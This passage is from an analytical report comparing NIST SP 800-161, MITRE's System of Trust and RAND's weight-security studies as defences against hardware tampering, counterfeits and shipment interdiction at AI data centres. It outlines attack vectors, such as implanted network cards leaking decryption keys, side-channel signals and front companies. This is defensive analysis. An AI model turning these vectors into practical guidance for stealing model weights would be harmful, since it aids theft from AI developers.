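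Inspection (SR-10) takes place before first use and periodically afterwards. The operator would check the seals, photograph the boards and compare them with a board known to be genuine, and repeat this after repairs. NIST SP 800-161 does not specify a method, whereas Thiergart and colleagues call for X-rays and electrical tests. For firmware, a separate integrity control (SI-7) recommends checking digital signatures or checksums, neither of which CAPEC-522 includes. A checksum is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file.

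Under the component authenticity control (SR-11), the buyer adopts an anti-counterfeit policy, trains staff to follow it, uses authorised suppliers where possible and scans critical components for counterfeits. An AI operator would buy accelerators only from the manufacturer or its authorised sellers, and ask the manufacturer to confirm each serial number. The control also covers repairs, since a technician could install a counterfeit part.

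### Access, maintenance and disposal

For physical access (PE-2), NIST SP 800-161 recommends specifying what each person may do, such as look at equipment, alter it, connect something to it or remove it. A cooling engineer at an AI data centre could then be allowed to enter the hall but not to open a rack. Other controls call for vetting contractors, monitoring them on site and cancelling their access promptly when their work ends. Security staff should also consider wiretaps and other hidden listening devices when they plan searches of the building (PE-3(2)).

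The MA family of controls covers maintenance. Contractors' technicians face the same rules as employees (MA-5), and the operator inspects the tools they use (MA-3). The operator should erase a faulty board's data before sending it for repair, and the board should be tested for malicious additions before it returns (MA-4(3)). Spare parts should come from the original maker if possible, otherwise from an authorised distributor, and failing that from an authorised reseller (MA-6). An operator that has to buy elsewhere should assess the risk and check whether the seller has a history of counterfeits or a criminal record. It can avoid this by keeping its own stock of spares, such as network cards.

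The one sentence of advice on disposal (SR-12) is that the security team can help set policies and techniques. A control on storage media (MP-6) is more useful because it requires the organisation to erase data before anyone reuses or discards a device. An AI operator would wipe its drives on site and destroy those that held model weights. It would also record the serial numbers of the accelerators it scraps, so the maker could recognise them if someone later sold them as new.

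Boyens and colleagues mark some controls as a baseline, the minimum they consider relevant to supply-chain risk. They also mark the controls that contractors should pass down to subcontractors.

| Control | In the baseline? | Marked for subcontractors? |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier assessment (SR-6) | No | No |
| Provenance (SR-4) | No | No |
| Delivery and removal (PE-16) | Yes | No |
| Tracking equipment (PE-20) | No | No |
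| Concealment and misdirection (SC-30) | No | No |
| Tamper resistance and detection (SR-9) | No | No |
| Inspection (SR-10) | Yes | Yes |
| Firmware integrity (SI-7) | Yes | Yes |
| Component authenticity (SR-11) | Yes | No |
| Physical access permissions (PE-2) | Yes | Yes |
| Maintenance personnel (MA-5) | Yes | No |
| Disposal (SR-12) | Yes | No |

The baseline has too few controls for an AI company that expects a state to target its shipments. It leaves out tracking and concealment, the two controls aimed most directly at interception. It also leaves out the control that adds tamper-resistant features, even though one purpose of inspection is to confirm that those features are in place.

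### A worked example: counterfeit telecoms parts

An appendix shows how to choose between controls. The user describes a threat and multiplies its likelihood by its impact to get the risk exposure. If the exposure is more than the organisation will accept, the user looks for the cheapest set of controls that reduces it to an acceptable level. Six invented scenarios illustrate the method, and the second is about counterfeit hardware.

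A fictional buyer, ABC Company, has a system containing more than 1,000 copies of a $200 telecommunications part. About a tenth of them need replacing every year, and the original maker has stopped producing them. ABC can adapt the system to a newer part for about $1 million or keep buying the old one from secondary sellers. The system must last ten more years and be available 99.9 percent of the time.

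The attackers in the scenario are experienced counterfeiters who want money. Their copies look identical to the genuine part but use poorer materials, and they sell them at a discount as surplus stock. ABC's purchaser buys a batch, someone tests one part, and the rest go into storage until engineers need them. A copy might run for two years before failing, by which time ABC could have installed 200. Boyens and colleagues put the cost of extra parts at $160,000 over the ten years, based on 100 additional replacements a year for eight years. Each failure would also disrupt the system for one to four hours.

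| | Without new controls | With the chosen controls |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | High: 25 percent a year that a part fails early | Low: 8 percent a year |
| Impact | Moderate: one to four hours of downtime | Low: a spare part takes over |
| Risk exposure | Medium: availability falls to 99.4 percent | Low |

At 99.4 percent availability, the system would be down for about 53 hours a year instead of the permitted nine. ABC will accept less than a 10 percent chance per year of missing its availability target, so it has to act. (The appendix gives that target as 99 percent in this one place, presumably by mistake, since 99.4 percent would meet it.)

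ABC decides to spend $80,000 on stricter purchasing and acceptance tests. Trained inspectors will examine parts with digital imaging, check serial numbers and digital signatures, and run electrical tests on a sample, and no part will leave quarantine until it passes. ABC will also spend $100,000 on redundant parts for the most critical connections and look for more suppliers. The $180,000 total is far below the $1 million for adapting the system, and the likelihood falls to 8 percent, just within the limit. Boyens and colleagues say the plan is also cheaper than living with the counterfeits. But it costs more than the $160,000 in extra parts, so their conclusion depends on the cost of staff time and outages, which they do not estimate.

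An AI company could use the same method but would need different controls. Suppose the parts were network cards that worked perfectly but also copied data to an attacker. No early failure would alert the owner, and redundant cards would give the attacker more compromised hardware. Acceptance tests would still be useful, although an electrical test might pass a card whose hidden function was inactive. The likelihood of tampering would also be much harder to estimate. ABC can calculate a failure rate from its maintenance records, but an AI company has no record of how often spies open its shipments.

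The third scenario is closer to state espionage. A chip company wants to use a factory in a country with a history of stealing technology, and a committee puts the chance of harmful, undetected changes to the chip at 30 percent. Changing supplier would reduce the impact by 80 percent and raise costs by 40 percent. Better tracing would reduce the impact by 10 percent and stricter control of information by 20 percent, and each would raise costs by 20 percent. The committee still keeps the factory and combines several cheaper measures, including labels that are hard to copy. A buyer of leading AI chips might have to do the same, because TSMC makes almost all of them.

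### The counterfeit Cisco scheme

A real case is a harder test of the controls. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *CEO of Dozens of Companies Sentenced to 78 Months in Prison* (2024), Florida resident Onur Aksoy imported tens of thousands of altered network devices from China and Hong Kong and sold them as new Cisco equipment. He ran the scheme from at least 2013 to at least 2022 through at least 19 companies, about 15 Amazon storefronts and at least 10 eBay storefronts, which together took in more than $100 million. The Department now estimates the devices' retail value at hundreds of millions of dollars, down from the figure of over $1 billion it gave when it announced the indictment (U.S. Department of Justice, 2022).

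Most of the devices were older, cheaper models, some of which previous owners had sold or thrown away. Counterfeiters in China used pirated software, extra components, and fake labels and boxes to make them look like newer models. Customers included hospitals, schools and the US armed forces. Investigators found the devices in classified information systems and in systems supporting F-15, F-18 and F-22 fighters. Many of the devices failed. The Department describes a fraud for profit and does not report that any device was used to spy on its owner, but a spy could have sold equipment through the same storefronts.

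The rule on authorised sellers (SR-11 and MA-6) is the control most likely to have stopped the scheme, and it would have done so before the buyer paid. Cisco sent Aksoy seven letters between 2014 and 2019 demanding an end to the sales, so a buyer who asked Cisco about one of his companies would probably have had a clear answer. Supplier assessment would have been less reliable because Aksoy traded under many company names, used an alias with customs and gave Cisco forged documents. A search for criminal charges would have found nothing until the indictment in July 2022, though customs had been seizing shipments since 2014, about 180 in all.

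The next chance to catch the counterfeits was inspection on arrival. The packaging made the devices look factory-sealed, so an inspector who only glanced at the box would have seen nothing wrong. One who opened a device and compared it with a genuine unit could have seen an older board with parts added. Electronic testing might not have been enough, because some of the added components were there to defeat Cisco's check that the hardware was genuine. This matters to AI operators because attestation also relies on a device to prove what it is. Attestation on a modern accelerator may be much harder to fool, but the case is a good argument for also inspecting the inside of the device.

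The last chance to expose the scheme came after the devices were installed, when failures across many customers could have revealed it. MA-8 asks owners to track how often components fail and to report unusual results to suppliers and to a data exchange shared by government and industry. Better disposal would have helped earlier, by keeping discarded equipment away from the counterfeiters.

This assumes that buyers were following the guidance, but some of the most sensitive buyers had no duty to. Classified systems are national security systems, so NIST's guidelines apply to them only with special approval. NIST also does not mark component authenticity as a control for subcontractors, who could have bought a cheap switch online for a government project.

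### Controls without a list of attacks

SP 800-161 covers policies, roles and contracts at length, but most of it does not explain how someone might tamper with a server. The appendix on risk exposure tells users to list possible attack methods themselves and refers them to a government task force's report for more examples. The six scenarios include a tax on circuit boards and a manager who buys unsuitable routers to save money, but none involves anyone opening a shipment in transit. Another appendix does give examples of threat sources, and SP 800-30, one of Miller's sources, lists hostile acts. Even so, someone who relied on SP 800-161 alone could set up a good process without knowing which attacks to look for.

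Defenders of SP 800-161 can answer that many controls work without a list of attacks. An inspector who compares a board with a genuine one can notice an extra chip, no matter who added it or where. A purchasing rule that excludes a fraudster also excludes a spy who sells through the same shop. Such controls can stop methods that no catalogue lists, which is valuable when the likely attackers are states that keep their methods secret.

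This answer is convincing for purchasing and building access, but less so for inspection. No operator can take apart every component, so SP 800-161 calls for tamper protection, inspection and scanning of critical ones "at a minimum". It defines critical components largely by how much the organisation's work depends on them. An AI operator applying that test would put accelerators first and might leave out the management controller, which does none of the model's arithmetic but is easier to tamper with. CAPEC's pattern for compromised server motherboards would point the operator to the controller. The two are best used together, with CAPEC to decide what to inspect and SP 800-161 to make sure somebody has the job, the budget and the contractual right to inspect it.

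### How far agencies have adopted it

Even agencies with a duty to manage supply-chain risk have been slow to do so. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, assessed 23 civilian agencies on seven basic practices drawn mainly from SP 800-161, such as reviewing potential suppliers and setting up executive oversight. GAO's *Federal Agencies Need to Take Urgent Action to Manage Supply Chain Risks* (2020) reported that none had fully implemented all seven and that 14 had implemented none. According to HSToday, officials most often cited a lack of federal guidance as the reason, although NIST had published the first version of SP 800-161 five years earlier.

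The same month that report came out, investigators discovered that attackers had used SolarWinds, a widely used network-management product, to get into other organisations' systems. GAO repeated its finding about the 23 agencies in testimony to Congress in 2021. The audit and the testimony both came before Revision 1, so they show how agencies treated the older guidance but not whether the new version works better.

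The Defense Department did better in GAO's 2023 review, having fully implemented four of the seven practices and partially implemented the other three. The partially implemented practices included reviewing potential suppliers and detecting counterfeit and compromised products before using them. Investigators had found Aksoy's devices in systems that support the department's fighter jets.

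## MITRE's System of Trust: questions about suppliers and products

MITRE's System of Trust lists questions that can be used in the supplier assessments NIST recommends. Version 1.4.1, dated 22 September 2025, contains 701 risk factors and 1,363 risk measures (MITRE, 2025). A risk factor is a specific concern about a supplier, product or service, such as an insecure chip factory. A risk measure is a question that helps assess that concern, such as whether only authorised staff can enter the fabrication area. In January 2026, the list's web page, MITRE's *SoT Body of Knowledge*, still offered 1.4.1 as the current version.

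A buyer can use these questions before choosing a server maker, when there is no equipment to inspect and no attack to analyse with a kill chain.

### Three branches and 15 categories

The System of Trust organizes its risk factors into a hierarchy of 243 categories. The 15 top-level categories fall into three branches, and a buyer of AI servers would need all three.

| Branch | Top-level categories | Whom or what an AI company would assess |
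|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | Financial stability, organisational security, susceptibility, quality culture, organisational effectiveness, ethics, external influences | The company that builds the server |
| Supplies | Malicious taint, counterfeit, hygiene, availability | The server and its parts |
| Services | Quality, resilience, security, integrity | The freight company, the warehouse, the data-centre operator |

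MITRE's *System of Trust Framework*, an overview of the method, gives the number of top-level categories as 14, probably because MITRE added supply availability later.

Malicious taint and counterfeit are the categories closest to hardware tampering. MITRE defines both as deliberate violations of legal or business norms. Taint concerns a product's integrity and includes the intent to cause harm, while counterfeit concerns its authenticity. A network card with an implant is tainted even if the right company made it. Another category, hygiene, covers unintended weaknesses, such as poor passwords at a chip factory.

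Much of the list is irrelevant to AI, including risk factors for roller bearings and advertising agencies, and empty categories for foodstuffs. Some of the rest depends on the user's politics, because many questions refer to a "country of concern" and each user decides which countries those are. Two buyers could therefore answer honestly and reach opposite views of the same supplier.

### From profile to score

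An assessor begins with either a profile, a ready-made selection of risks for a particular use, or a few scoping questions that narrow the list of risks. The organisation then fits the selection to its aims, resources, time and legal powers, and the assessor answers the remaining yes-or-no questions. For some answers, MITRE points to company filings, sanctions notices and news of indictments. Others have to come from the supplier, a certification body or, for governments, intelligence agencies. The user can adjust the weight of each risk, and a scoring algorithm then combines the weights and answers to show the supplier's strengths and weaknesses.

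MITRE's web application for this work, the Risk Model Manager, was still in beta in June 2026. In the planned public version, users could view the list and build a profile but not record answers. They would export the profile as a spreadsheet and complete it on their own systems, since an assessment can contain sensitive information.

MITRE describes the scoring algorithm without giving a formula, so the example below adds the weights of the concerns that apply. The questions are based on MITRE's, but the two server makers, their answers and the weights are invented.

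| Concern | First weights | Second weights | Maker A | Maker B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised people can enter the board-assembly area | 25 | 25 | No | No |
| The maker does not require tamper-evident packaging | 20 | 10 | No | Yes |
| An owner has links to a country of concern | 20 | 40 | Yes | No |
| A state has targeted the maker for espionage in the past year | 15 | 15 | No | No |
| Someone has diverted its carrier's shipments | 15 | 5 | No | Yes |
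| The maker has too little cash for its short-term debts | 5 | 5 | Yes | No |
| **Risk score out of 100** | | | **25, then 45** | **35, then 15** |

With the first weights, A is the safer choice, with a risk score of 25 against B's 35. An assessor who worries more about foreign owners and less about transport would use the second weights and choose B, which scores 15 against A's 45, even though neither company has changed. If the buyer can't find out who may enter A's assembly area and counts the unknown as a risk, A's score under the first weights doubles to 50, which is higher than B's.

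Some questions also overlap. MITRE asks whether anyone has intercepted a carrier's shipments ever, in the past year and in the past month, so one interception last week produces three yeses. Counting it three times might be a sensible way to give recent events more weight, but the user should decide deliberately whether to do that. The user also has to check which answer to each question is the bad one. For example, yes is a good answer to whether a factory restricts access to its equipment, but a bad answer to whether the supplier lacks an audit.

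### Which hardware concerns come with questions

Each risk factor has almost two measures on average, but the measures are very unevenly spread. About half the factors in the areas closest to hardware tampering have none, which leaves the assessor with a risk to consider but no question to ask the supplier.

| Area | Risk factors | Factors with no measure |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious taint: manufacturing | 10 | 4 |
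| Malicious taint: logistics and transport | 4 | 3 |
| Malicious taint: packaging | 10 | 7 |
| Malicious taint: facilities | 3 | 0 |
| Malicious taint: maintenance | 4 | 4 |
| Malicious taint: other | 19 | 8 |
| Counterfeit | 42 | 11 |
| The supplier's hardware design and testing | 9 | 9 |
| Integrity of microelectronics | 8 | 7 |
| Tamper tolerance | 5 | 5 |
| **Total** | **114** | **58** |

(A few of these factors concern software or mechanical parts, and one of the 58 has its measures in another part of the list.)

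Some of the best questions are about manufacturing. An assessor would ask who may use the equipment that makes chips and boards, who supplied that equipment, and whether tests show that a finished chip matches its electrical design. Other questions are nearly impossible to answer well, such as whether tests show that a packaged chip provides only its intended functions. An honest accelerator maker would have to say no, because malicious circuits can be small enough for tests to miss. The assessor would also ask whether a US defence agency has accredited the chip factory as trusted. Since TSMC makes almost all leading AI chips, the answer would hardly help a buyer choose between them.

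All three facilities factors have measures, but 18 of the 19 rely on assessments against ISA 62443, a family of security standards for industrial control systems. Typically the question is whether such an assessment produced significant findings. A factory that has never been assessed can truthfully answer no, and would look better than an assessed factory with significant findings. The remaining question, whether the factory checks the identity of people who enter, doesn't depend on an assessment.

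The logistics factors cover the right concerns for someone expecting interdiction, including weak chain-of-custody procedures, staff who don't follow them, and sensitive goods kept in ordinary storage. Only one factor has a measure, which is whether the company uses a transportation management system (software for planning and tracking shipments). A company could use this software well and still leave shipments unguarded.

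MITRE repeats the same five packaging questions for boxes, pallets and shipping containers. They cover the supplier's rules: whether the contract requires shrink wrap or similar protection, whether the supplier and its own suppliers must use tamper-evident packaging, and whether the supplier inspects what it receives. The factors about the delivery itself have no measures, but a buyer could easily turn them into checks. For example, one factor is inner packaging, such as trays and reels, that differs from what the manufacturer normally uses. A warehouse worker could check for this in a minute using a photograph of the normal packaging.

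Maintenance has four factors but no measures. The most original factor is about repair firms that charge much less than the manufacturer, because someone who wants to tamper with the equipment might be subsidising them. Neither a network monitor nor an inspection on delivery would reveal the subsidy. Another factor treats the manufacturer's control of maintenance as a risk because the manufacturer may push unnecessary upgrades or replacements. A buyer who took both factors seriously would struggle to find an acceptable provider, so the importance of each factor should depend on the threat. For an AI company worried about theft of its model weights, a suspiciously cheap repair firm matters far more than an unnecessary upgrade.

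The most serious gap for AI companies is in tamper tolerance. Four of its five factors concern a device's root of trust, the part it relies on to verify everything else, and whether the device can demonstrate one when it starts, while it runs and during upgrades. Attestation depends on a root of trust. A buyer could write the missing questions fairly easily, such as whether an accelerator can prove at start-up that it is running the maker's signed firmware. Thiergart and colleagues already ask for a test of that kind.

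### Counterfeits

The counterfeit category is much more practical, and often reads like instructions for an inspector. On a chip, the inspector looks for misspelled words, the wrong logo or typeface, a false country of origin, bent leads and laser burns from re-marking. An X-ray can show broken or missing wires inside the package, or that it contains no silicon. An acoustic microscope can find old markings under "blacktopping", a fresh coating that hides where a chip came from. CAPEC's entries on counterfeit parts have hardly any comparable detail.

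MITRE also asks whether authorities have reported counterfeits of particular kinds of chip, including graphics processors, the family most AI accelerators belong to. The reports come from bodies such as the Government-Industry Data Exchange Program, through which US agencies and companies share warnings about parts. The question helps only after someone else has discovered the counterfeit.

Six factors cover legitimate factories that make more of a product than the brand owner authorised. The extra units might be perfect copies made on an unofficial night shift. Checking for bad printing would not expose them, so MITRE looks at the factory's materials, shifts and idle time. Five of the six factors have no measure, and the sixth is about software and controllers that regulate the speed of the line. One factor treats any production line that doesn't run around the clock as a risk, which would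 flag many honest factories.

Several of these questions would have helped the buyers of Aksoy's fake Cisco devices. The list covers scuffs, faded boards and markings that differ from a genuine sample. It also includes questions a buyer could have asked before ordering, such as whether counterfeits of the product are circulating on the grey market and whether the seller has been in business for less than three years.

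The same inspection would probably miss tampering by a spy, because a genuine network card with altered firmware still has the right logo and typeface and all its internal wires. In a System of Trust assessment of espionage risk, a clean counterfeit inspection should therefore carry only limited weight.

### Access to installed equipment

AI developers that rent computing capacity depend on the operator to keep strangers away from the servers. MITRE's System of Trust covers this in a short category on physical access to service infrastructure, with three factors and five questions. The questions are whether unauthorised people can physically reach the hardware, whether they can reach its software, whether they can get into the building, whether the operator logs everyone who enters, and whether it reviews all the logs.

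Those are good questions to put in a rental contract, and a customer can ask to see the logs. But four of the five would not expose an authorised technician who plants a device, and the log would show only that the technician had a reason to be there. NIST goes further and advises specifying what each person may do to the equipment.

The list also includes a question that is rare in supplier questionnaires, about whether electromagnetic signals from a supplier's buildings travel far enough for outsiders to receive them. Someone could collect such signals without entering the premises, so access logs would not help to detect them. The question appears under the supplier's own security, but a developer could also put it to a data-centre operator.

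An assessor also asks whether a product sends data to a country of concern and whether it carries out commands from there. These questions could reveal an implant that is already working. They match the kill chain's command-and-control stage and, like that stage, are weak against devices that never communicate. Because they cover only countries of concern, an attacker can also evade both by renting a server in a friendly country.

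### Ownership, influence and espionage

The System of Trust's clearest advantage over an attack catalogue is its questions about the people behind a product. CAPEC treats a malicious insider at a chip design company only as an attacker with access, while in the System of Trust MITRE asks why someone there might cooperate with a foreign state and who could make them do it.

Thirteen measures cover foreign ownership, from any share up to a majority. Others cover owners nobody can identify, mergers with foreign companies, and income from abroad, with thresholds at 25, 50 and 75 percent. These questions could help expose a front company, such as the one behind the pagers that exploded in Lebanon in 2024. Twelve measures cover coercion, in which a foreign government uses investigations, lawsuits or trade restrictions to make a company or its managers do what it wants. A state might get an implant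 into an AI server by threatening the manufacturer, without having to break in.

A loyal supplier can also be a target. Under susceptibility, MITRE asks whether states or competitors have spied on the company, whether staff take work laptops to countries of concern, and whether anyone escorts foreign visitors. It also asks whether the supplier has publicly linked itself to a sensitive customer or project. AI companies and their suppliers often announce large orders, from which a spy can learn whose factory to watch. Keeping these orders private is an easy way to reduce the risk, and it fits the advice from Miller and NIST to conceal who will use a component.

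The answers to the espionage questions depend on evidence, so a supplier whose good security team catches spies may look worse than a careless one that has noticed nothing. Leading chip companies are such obvious targets that an honest answer would probably be yes for all of them. Many questions also refer to "credible" information, which under MITRE's glossary can include circumstantial evidence or reasonable suspicion. This low standard is defensible for deciding where to investigate further, but it is a poor basis for rejecting a supplier.

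Some questions are worse, such as whether any employee is a current or former citizen of a country of concern and whether the company has sponsored visas for such people. Almost any large chip designer would fail both. These questions measure where people come from rather than what they have done, and a buyer who gave them much weight could push suppliers towards discrimination by national origin, which US employment law forbids. An AI company would lose little by setting their weights to zero and keeping the questions about actual ties to a foreign government.

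### When a third party does the tampering

Suppose a server maker has trustworthy owners, loyal staff and a well-guarded factory, but a foreign agency opens one of its crates in a warehouse. The maker's score stays the same because it has done nothing wrong. Critics could fairly say that a questionnaire about suppliers assesses the wrong party in this case, because the attacker doesn't need the supplier's help in an interdiction.

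Suppliers influence how easy their goods are to intercept, because they choose the packaging, the carrier and the storage, and decide whether a customer who suspects tampering has anyone to call. The logistics and packaging categories cover all of these. The System of Trust also treats carriers and warehouses as service providers, with risk factors of their own. One of these factors, on shipments open to interception or diversion, has eight measures, while the factor under malicious taint that covers chips intercepted between production and delivery has none. An assessor who examined only the server maker and the server would therefore miss most of the questions on interception.

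The eight measures are weaker than their number suggests. Six are about whether anyone has diverted or intercepted the carrier's shipments before, over various periods. The carrier may not know, because a successful interdiction is secret. The other two are about unnecessarily long or complex routes. An assessor can answer these from a map, but they could conflict with NIST's suggestion to vary routes at random, since a randomised route may look needlessly complicated. The three questions about warehouses cover whether the building is very large, holds many kinds of goods, or stores goods connected with a country of concern, but not whether it has guards, cameras or locks.

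The System of Trust only partly addresses the interception of shipments. A buyer can use it to choose a carrier with short routes and a supplier that seals its boxes, which makes interception harder. But an assessment describes a company's general habits when it was assessed, and an attacker may intercept a single crate months later. Somebody still has to inspect that crate. The System of Trust also doesn't describe the steps or skills an interceptor would need, so CAPEC remains the better guide to what the inspector should look for.

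### Evidence of use

MITRE built the list from existing questionnaires and earlier classifications of supply-chain risk, and mapped 295 policies, laws and regulations issued over more than seventy years. These broad sources explain why the list covers so much more than technology, but they don't show that the scores are accurate. MITRE's two web pages on the framework don't name any organisation that has used it to choose a supplier, or include any comparison of scores with later events. MITRE was setting up a process for organisations to publicise their adoption of the framework, which may eventually produce some evidence.

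The list contains mistakes that heavy use would probably have exposed. Two factors about passwords have titles about incident response. The only measure for sub-suppliers in countries of concern is about altered trade secrets. A maintenance factor on administrator access repeats the definition of the one on cheap repair firms. Two factors about moving and buying physical goods are filed under software. An assessor could correct these mistakes in the exported spreadsheet, but an automatic score might include them without anyone noticing.

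Testing the scores against espionage would be very hard, because few interceptions become public. Testing them against counterfeiting would be easier. Researchers could score known sellers of fake equipment, such as Aksoy's companies, alongside authorised dealers, and see whether the questions distinguish the two groups. They would need to use only information available before the arrests.

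## RAND's lists of ways to steal AI weights and insights

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) lists 38 ways, called attack vectors, to steal the weights of a leading AI model. The list starts from what a thief would take, whereas anyone who uses CAPEC, SP 800-161 or the System of Trust has to work out separately what a thief would gain from a tampered server. The vectors fall into nine categories, from software flaws to bribery. Seven vectors involve physical access and three involve the supply chain. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same method to the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper, and lists 44 vectors.

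### Five attackers and five levels of security

The 2024 list comes from published sources and interviews with 32 specialists, 14 of them senior staff at leading AI companies. The list includes a vector if there was evidence of a real attack, if most of the specialists who commented on it thought it was new but likely, or if several of them described attacks that had never become public. ATT&CK would miss many of these unpublicized attacks. Readers can't check the specialists' accounts, but they are probably the only way to learn about some state operations.

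RAND also defined five levels of attacker, which it labels OC1 to OC5, for "operational capacity".

| Attacker | People and time | Budget | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, for days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One capable professional, for weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, for months, or an insider | $1 million | Criminal groups, disgruntled employees |
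| OC4 | 100 specialists with state resources, for a year | $10 million | Many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists with state resources, for years | $1 billion | The top-priority operations of the most capable states |

Each attacker has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, which is the protection needed to stop it. Thiergart and colleagues plan for OC5, and their SL5 standard takes its name from this scale. An AI company can face a serious attack without being a state's top priority, because the most capable states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year.

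The specialists rated how feasible each vector was for each attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). The rating is roughly the chance that a single operation would succeed against an average technology company with only SL1 protection. An operation succeeds if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if other attacks must follow. If a vector scores above 1 for an attacker, the measures against it belong in that attacker's security level. Eight vectors scored 1 for the three weaker attackers and higher for states, and RAND warned that many companies may not be thinking about these vectors.

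These ratings understate the danger from an attacker who keeps trying. An agency with a one-in-ten chance of successfully tampering with any one crate would have about a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. The ratings are least certain for hardware tampering. The specialists largely agreed about ordinary hacking, but their answers varied widely on physical and supply-chain attacks, and they disagreed more about states than about weaker attackers.

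### The physical and supply-chain vectors

The table lists the ten physical and supply-chain vectors from 2024, with RAND's comments on the difficulty of each. The judgements on tampered equipment and outside code come from Brass-Gershovich and colleagues.

| Vector | What the attacker does | How hard it is |
|---|---|---|
| Direct physical access | Breaks in, or enters as a cleaner, technician or employee | Often possible unless security is exceptional |
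| Portable devices | Leaves a USB stick or cable for staff to plug in | Fairly easy; a cable with a hidden remote-control chip costs $180 |
| Devices in other locations | Steals or alters laptops and phones in homes, hotels or airports | Ranges from simple theft to searches by border officials |
| Evasion of access controls | Hacks cameras, alarms or digital locks | A homemade device could open some hotel locks |
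| Penetration of hardware security | Drills into, freezes or electrically disturbs a protected chip | Probably only for large organisations that often carry out physical attacks |
| Armed break-in | Drugs or overpowers the guards | Needs a trained team; costly and easier to trace |
| Military takeover | Seizes the building | Only for states and exceptionally large criminal organisations |
| Services and equipment | Tampers with something the company buys or uses | For hardware, much harder for OC1 and OC2 |
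| Code and infrastructure | Plants malicious code in software the company builds on | Software attacks of this kind are feasible for every attacker |
| Vendors with access | Attacks a supplier that holds the company's data | A subcontractor's stolen password let attackers into a US government agency |

RAND explains how physical access can lead to stolen weights, which CAPEC's entry on replaced components does not. Encryption alone is not enough, because an intruder can install a device that records a password, or software that waits until an authorised user unlocks the data. Signals that leak from a chip, such as its power use or radio emissions, probably carry data too slowly to copy a whole model, but they can reveal the key that decrypts it. The same reasoning applies to implants, since a network card altered in a warehouse could send out the short key and the attacker could obtain the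 encrypted files some other way.

Because states reuse the tools they develop, an attack can cost them less than it would from scratch, which is the figure analysts often use to judge whether an attack is realistic. An agency that already has an implant for a common management controller pays only to put it into the next server.

The vector for services and equipment is too broad to help much with planning. It covers accelerators, wiring in the walls, printers, operating systems and chat software. An amateur might exploit a flaw in a chat program but could hardly intercept a rack of accelerators, so an operator can't use a single rating for the whole vector to judge who might tamper with its servers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues separate hardware from software when they discuss their results, but keep the combined vector in their list.

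### Hardware measures at the higher security levels

SL3 is meant to stop criminal groups and insiders, so most of its physical measures concern the building. At least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints should separate the servers from any public space. Guards search for intruders frequently, for example every hour, and for unauthorised devices about once a month. The company buys all its equipment from suppliers it has reviewed and avoids any that face allegations of espionage. These supplier checks would not protect a trusted manufacturer's equipment while it is being shipped to the data centre.

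At SL4, RAND no longer trusts general-purpose hardware where security matters most. Staff remove cameras, speakers and Wi-Fi parts from the machines that hold the weights, and remove the USB ports or fill them with epoxy. Even two employees acting together cannot reach the machines without further approval. All the hardware must pass an audit of its source code, and the 2024 report named network cards and graphics processors as a particularly large gap. The gap is serious because an attacker could easily swap a network card. SL4 also calls for confidential computing, which protects data while a processor is using it, although the versions available for graphics processors in 2024 had no protection against physical attacks.

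SL5 adds the closest inspections. Staff examine every device on the isolated network, perhaps weekly, for drill holes, bugs and replaced cables. The company makes its own hardware or buys hardware recommended by highly reliable sources, such as national security agencies. For models in everyday use, RAND proposes a new kind of sealed module that would run the model without releasing its weights. The module's casing is supposed to meet "Security Level 6" of FIPS 140-3, a US standard for such devices, but that standard has only four levels, so no laboratory could test for Level 6.

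In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve with the products then available. The specialists it consulted also disagreed about what could stop states. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. An operator should therefore treat the higher levels as informed proposals, since nobody has shown that they work.

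### What changed in 2026

Insights are much harder to contain than weights. A valuable training technique may fit into a few lines of code or a short conversation, so an implant too slow to leak a model's weights could still leak the method for building the next model. Attackers also have more equipment to target, because researchers discuss insights in meeting rooms and keep them on laptops, so a company that inspected only its servers could miss an altered conference microphone.

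Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list nine physical vectors and four for the supply chain. The three additions are the removal of devices and storage, shoulder surfing (reading someone's screen in person), and front operations, in which a spy agency sets up a fake supplier, contractor or research partner. Front operations are especially relevant to hardware because a front company could sell a tampered device directly, without intercepting anything.

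The list changed more between 2024 and 2026 than the totals suggest. The 2026 report describes six of its 44 vectors as new and 38 as inherited from 2024. But 14 of the 44 names don't appear in the 2024 list, and eight of the original 38 names are gone. One of those eight was deliberate compromise of the machine-learning supply chain, which included tampering with graphics processors. Graphics processors still appear under services and equipment, so the 2026 list covers the threat, but less prominently.

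Brass-Gershovich and colleagues improve the coverage of hardware most by describing interdiction. In 2024 RAND named the equipment that an attacker might compromise but did not describe anyone intercepting it on the way to a buyer. In the newer account, an attacker can alter equipment during final assembly, between production lines, as it leaves the manufacturer or distributor, or in transit. The attacker may target one customer's order or a whole product line, and the manufacturer, carrier and integrator may all be unaware of it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite two reported interceptions as examples.

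RAND's insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) add to the measures for protecting weights. At ISL3, staff periodically select sensitive devices, audit their firmware and, where appropriate, take them apart to look for hidden radios, storage or keyloggers. This is one of the most practical checks in either report, and it appears two levels earlier than the detailed device inspections for weights. At ISL4, sensors on the racks detect movement or an opened door, and monitors detect unexpected radio signals.

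At ISL4, a company replaces hardware after a short, fixed period. This limits how long an implant can operate but gives an attacker more deliveries to intercept and more old equipment to recover. At ISL5, a company uses different suppliers for its most sensitive groups of projects, so that one corrupt supplier can't expose everything. This is feasible for laptops and network equipment but much harder for leading accelerators, because TSMC dominates their manufacture.

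The 2026 ratings rest on limited evidence about hardware. Of the 20 specialists who took part, three had expertise in hardware security and one in supply-chain attacks. The researchers combined the specialists' yes-or-no answers about feasibility and converted them to a five-point scale. A high score may therefore mean only that most of the group thought an attack was possible, not that it would usually succeed. Participants from traditional cybersecurity questioned whether advanced physical protection was worth the cost, while most of those from intelligence agencies considered it essential for defending against states. The intelligence specialists probably know more about such attacks, but companies can't easily check their secret evidence.

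### What the lists add, and what they lack

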